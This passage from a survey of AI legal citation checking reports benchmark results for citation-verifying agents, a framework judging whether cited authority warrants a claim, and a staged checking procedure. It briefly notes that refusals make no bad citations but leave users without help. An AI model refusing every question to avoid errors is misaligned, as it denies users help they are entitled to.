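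The researchers ran five models in this agent. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using Claude Opus 4.8 with CourtListener and web tools.

| System | Errors found | Flags that were correct | Average calls per excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without tools | 58.2% | 36.9% | none |
| GPT-5 agent | 84.4% | 40.8% | 15.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash agent | 66.9% | 16.9% | 9.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B agent | 65.0% | 28.9% | 9.3 |
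| GPT-OSS-120B agent | 55.1% | 21.1% | 16.8 |
| Qwen3-8B agent | 41.1% | 12.0% | 7.5 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | 15.4 |

The tools helped GPT-5 find many more errors, but most of its flags were still false alarms. Claude Code raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than a third of the errors.

False alarms would be more common in ordinary use, because about a quarter of the citations in the benchmark contain an error. Suppose a set of documents has 1,000 citations, of which 50 are wrong. If each system missed errors and raised false alarms at the same rates as in the benchmark, GPT-5 would flag about 420 citations, of which 42 would be wrong. Claude Code would flag about 92 and find 31 of the wrong ones. (This is a rough estimate, since one citation can attract several flags.)

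The type of error matters a great deal:

| Planted error | Found by GPT-5 agent | Found by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | 100.0% | 93.5% |
| Name of a different case | 100.0% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page within the right case | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| One or two words changed in a quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misstated ruling | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Page errors are hard to find partly because page numbers are often available only in commercial databases. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

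Gaps in CourtListener also caused false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 did better partly because it searched elsewhere, such as by looking for other opinions that cited the same case.

With GPT-5, the agent also ran out of steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, often after repeating failed searches. The excerpts averaged about 3.5 citations each, so GPT-5 made roughly four calls per citation. At that rate, the longest brief in the collection, with over 1,000 citations, would need more than 4,000 calls.

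The agents found more than ten citation errors that lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as citing volume 216 instead of 276. But CourtListener has no information on whether a decision is still good law, so an agent that relies on it can't answer the third question in the list above.

### Claims that the source doesn't mention

In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested only the reading step. They gave seven models the full text of a decision by New York's highest court and a one-line claim about it, written like the bracketed notes lawyers put after a citation. Each model had to decide whether the decision supported the claim, contradicted it or didn't address it. The benchmark, PARCEL, has 3,396 claims, all written by a language model. Half contradict the decision, and the rest are split evenly between supported and unaddressed claims.

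| Model | Correct overall | Contradicted claims accepted as supported | Unaddressed claims accepted as supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 94% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% | 4.4% | 48.8% |

On average, the models accepted 15.4% of the unaddressed claims as supported, compared with 4.3% of the contradicted ones. To reject an unaddressed claim, a model has to establish that nothing in a long document mentions the missing detail, whereas a contradiction is visible in the text. The hardest claims added a plausible precedent that the court never cited, and Llama-3.3-70B classified only 24% of these correctly.

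Gemini 3 Flash had the best score, but it may have had an advantage because it seems to have generated the claims. Its 97% is therefore weak evidence that it would do as well on claims generated by another model.

Models made some errors by relying on memory. One claim described a case as an appeal from a conviction for leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. The decision gave only the section number of the traffic law, but models often accepted the claim, apparently because they drew on memory of what that section covers. Demir and Canbaz count this as an error because the words aren't in the decision. The description is accurate, and a lawyer might well accept it. But a checker that fills gaps from memory could also approve an outdated date, so its instructions should require it to report anything that the cited text doesn't contain.

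Combining models may help, since all seven models were wrong together on only eight claims. But on 290 of the claims, at least three models were wrong, so their errors overlap too much for a simple majority vote to catch every error.

The scores are much higher than those of the agents that Liu and colleagues tested, which had to find the opinions themselves. The tasks differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that an agent could easily improve citation checking by saving the text it retrieves and giving it to the checker, which then doesn't have to search for it again.

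### The argument for legal warrant

In *Position*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) propose judging legal answers by whether the cited authority licenses the claim, a relation they call warrant. Warrant depends on the claim, the authority and the legal context, which includes the place, date, court and stage of the case. They argue that the source must do more than exist and support the claim. It must also apply in that context, be current and have the legal status that the answer gives it. A dissenting opinion, for example, doesn't warrant a statement about what the court decided.

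The main example is a user who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. An agent might say yes and cite Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). That rule is real and gives 30 days for ordinary civil cases, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party, as one is here.

The test applies only to consequential claims, meaning those that would plausibly change what the user does if they were false. A separate assessment covers whether the agent responded suitably, such as by answering, narrowing the answer, asking for a missing fact, warning the user, correcting a false premise or abstaining. A good-faith argument for changing the law can have warrant even if it would lose in court, as long as the answer labels it as an argument and states the current law accurately.

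To try out their labels, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote three answers to each of six questions: a standard answer with a real citation, a refusal and a properly qualified answer. They marked five of the 18 answers, all of them standard answers, as lacking warrant. But they had also marked three of those five as partially supported and two as unsupported. A simpler checker that confirmed that the source existed and rejected anything less than full support would have caught the same five.

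This doesn't refute the argument, because the support labels already take current law into account. One of the five answers cites *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* for the "undue burden" standard, the same overruled standard that Lexis+ AI presented as current. *Casey* does contain that standard, so a checker that read only the opinion would probably approve the answer. The AI Act's old date, cited to the 2024 text, would pass in the same way.

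Such failures also happen in practice. Magesh and colleagues tested three legal research products, and all three gave some answers that relied on inapplicable authority.

Checking that a source exists and supports the claim is therefore enough only if something else ensures that the source is current and fits the facts. A designer can add checks for currency and fit without adopting the whole framework. The researchers estimate that annotating a benchmark question with the full record, which they call a warrant card, takes 10 to 20 minutes, plus 20 to 40 minutes of legal review for difficult questions.

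The separate score for the response is worth keeping even in a simple evaluation. All six refusals had warrant because they made no unsupported claims, but none gave the user the available help. An evaluator who counted only bad citations would give a perfect score to an agent that refused every question.

### Whether citations lead people to check

Court records show that people don't always open the sources an AI cites. Liu and colleagues list cases in which lawyers told judges they hadn't had time to check AI-generated citations. But a lawyer who checks a citation and removes it before filing doesn't appear in these records, so the cases can't show what share of people check, or whether citations make people trust wrong answers more.

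Researchers could separate these effects by showing people the same answers, some of them wrong, with or without citations, and recording who opened the sources and who accepted the errors. If people accepted more wrong answers when citations were present, the citations would be increasing trust without enough checking to justify it.

Even people who open a source may miss the error. In the tests by Onweller and colleagues, most links led to working, relevant pages, so a quick glance would usually reassure them even when the page didn't support the claim.

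Cost also discourages checking. Commercial legal databases can charge up to $100 per query, according to Liu and colleagues, and people representing themselves often have no access to them. But in Canada, the free database CanLII covers court judgments from across the country, and one tribunal noted that a simple search there shows whether a case exists.

An interface can make citations easier to check by displaying the cited passage and its version date next to the claim. It should also show the surrounding paragraphs, because exceptions often appear in the paragraph after the cited passage.

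### A checking procedure

The procedure starts with the cheapest checks and leaves a person only those that need judgement.

| Step | Who or what does it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Save the text, identifier and version dates that the tool returned | Code | Retrieve the source again |
| 2. Split the answer into claims and match each one to its citation | Model | Find a source for an uncited claim or delete it |
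| 3. Look up the identifier and compare the name and number | Code | Try another database, then ask a person |
| 4. Find each quotation, date and amount in the saved text | Code | Correct it from the text |
| 5. Compare the text's dates and jurisdiction with the question | Code | Retrieve the right version |
| 6. Judge whether the passage supports the whole claim | A second model | Rewrite the claim from the passage |
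| 7. Read the passage and its exceptions with the user's facts in mind | Person | Narrow the answer, ask for facts or withdraw it |

Like the lookup tool, step 3 must distinguish "not found" from a failed lookup. Even "not found" doesn't prove that a case doesn't exist if the database is incomplete.

Code is well suited to checking exact quotations. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, Claude Code missed more than a quarter of the altered quotations, but an ordinary text comparison would catch every changed word if the full opinion were available. It would also flag harmless differences in punctuation, which a model or a person could then review.

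For American case law, step 5 needs a citator, a service that records how later decisions have treated a case. If the designer has no access to one, the answer should state that nobody has checked whether the case is still good law.

*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, includes useful rules for step 6. The checker receives only the claim and the source texts, and it labels partial support separately. A failed download doesn't count as a contradiction. Several cited sources can support a claim together, but a source that the answer didn't cite can't make a bad citation valid, even if it shows that the claim is true.

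When a citation fails, the software should ask the model to rewrite the sentence from the official text. Asking only for another citation for the same sentence would make the model more likely to look for a text that agrees with its memory.

In step 7, the person reads the source for every consequential claim, such as a deadline, a fine or a condition for a benefit. They also read the source for anything still unresolved after the earlier steps. If three of an answer's 18 claims are consequential, and each passage takes two minutes to read at $60 an hour, checking those three costs $6, compared with $36 for all 18.

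The person should also read a random sample of the claims that passed step 6, to estimate how many of them the source doesn't address. If the second model accepts 15% of such claims, about eight in every 50 will get through.

Suppose the agent gives the compliance officer the date 2 December 2027 and cites the amended Article 113. The answer passes the first six steps, but the reviewer then notices that the firm's system is a component of a regulated product, so the right date is 2 August 2028. The earlier steps can't catch this error because none of them uses facts about the product. If no reviewer is available, the agent should ask the officer which annex covers the system before it gives a date.
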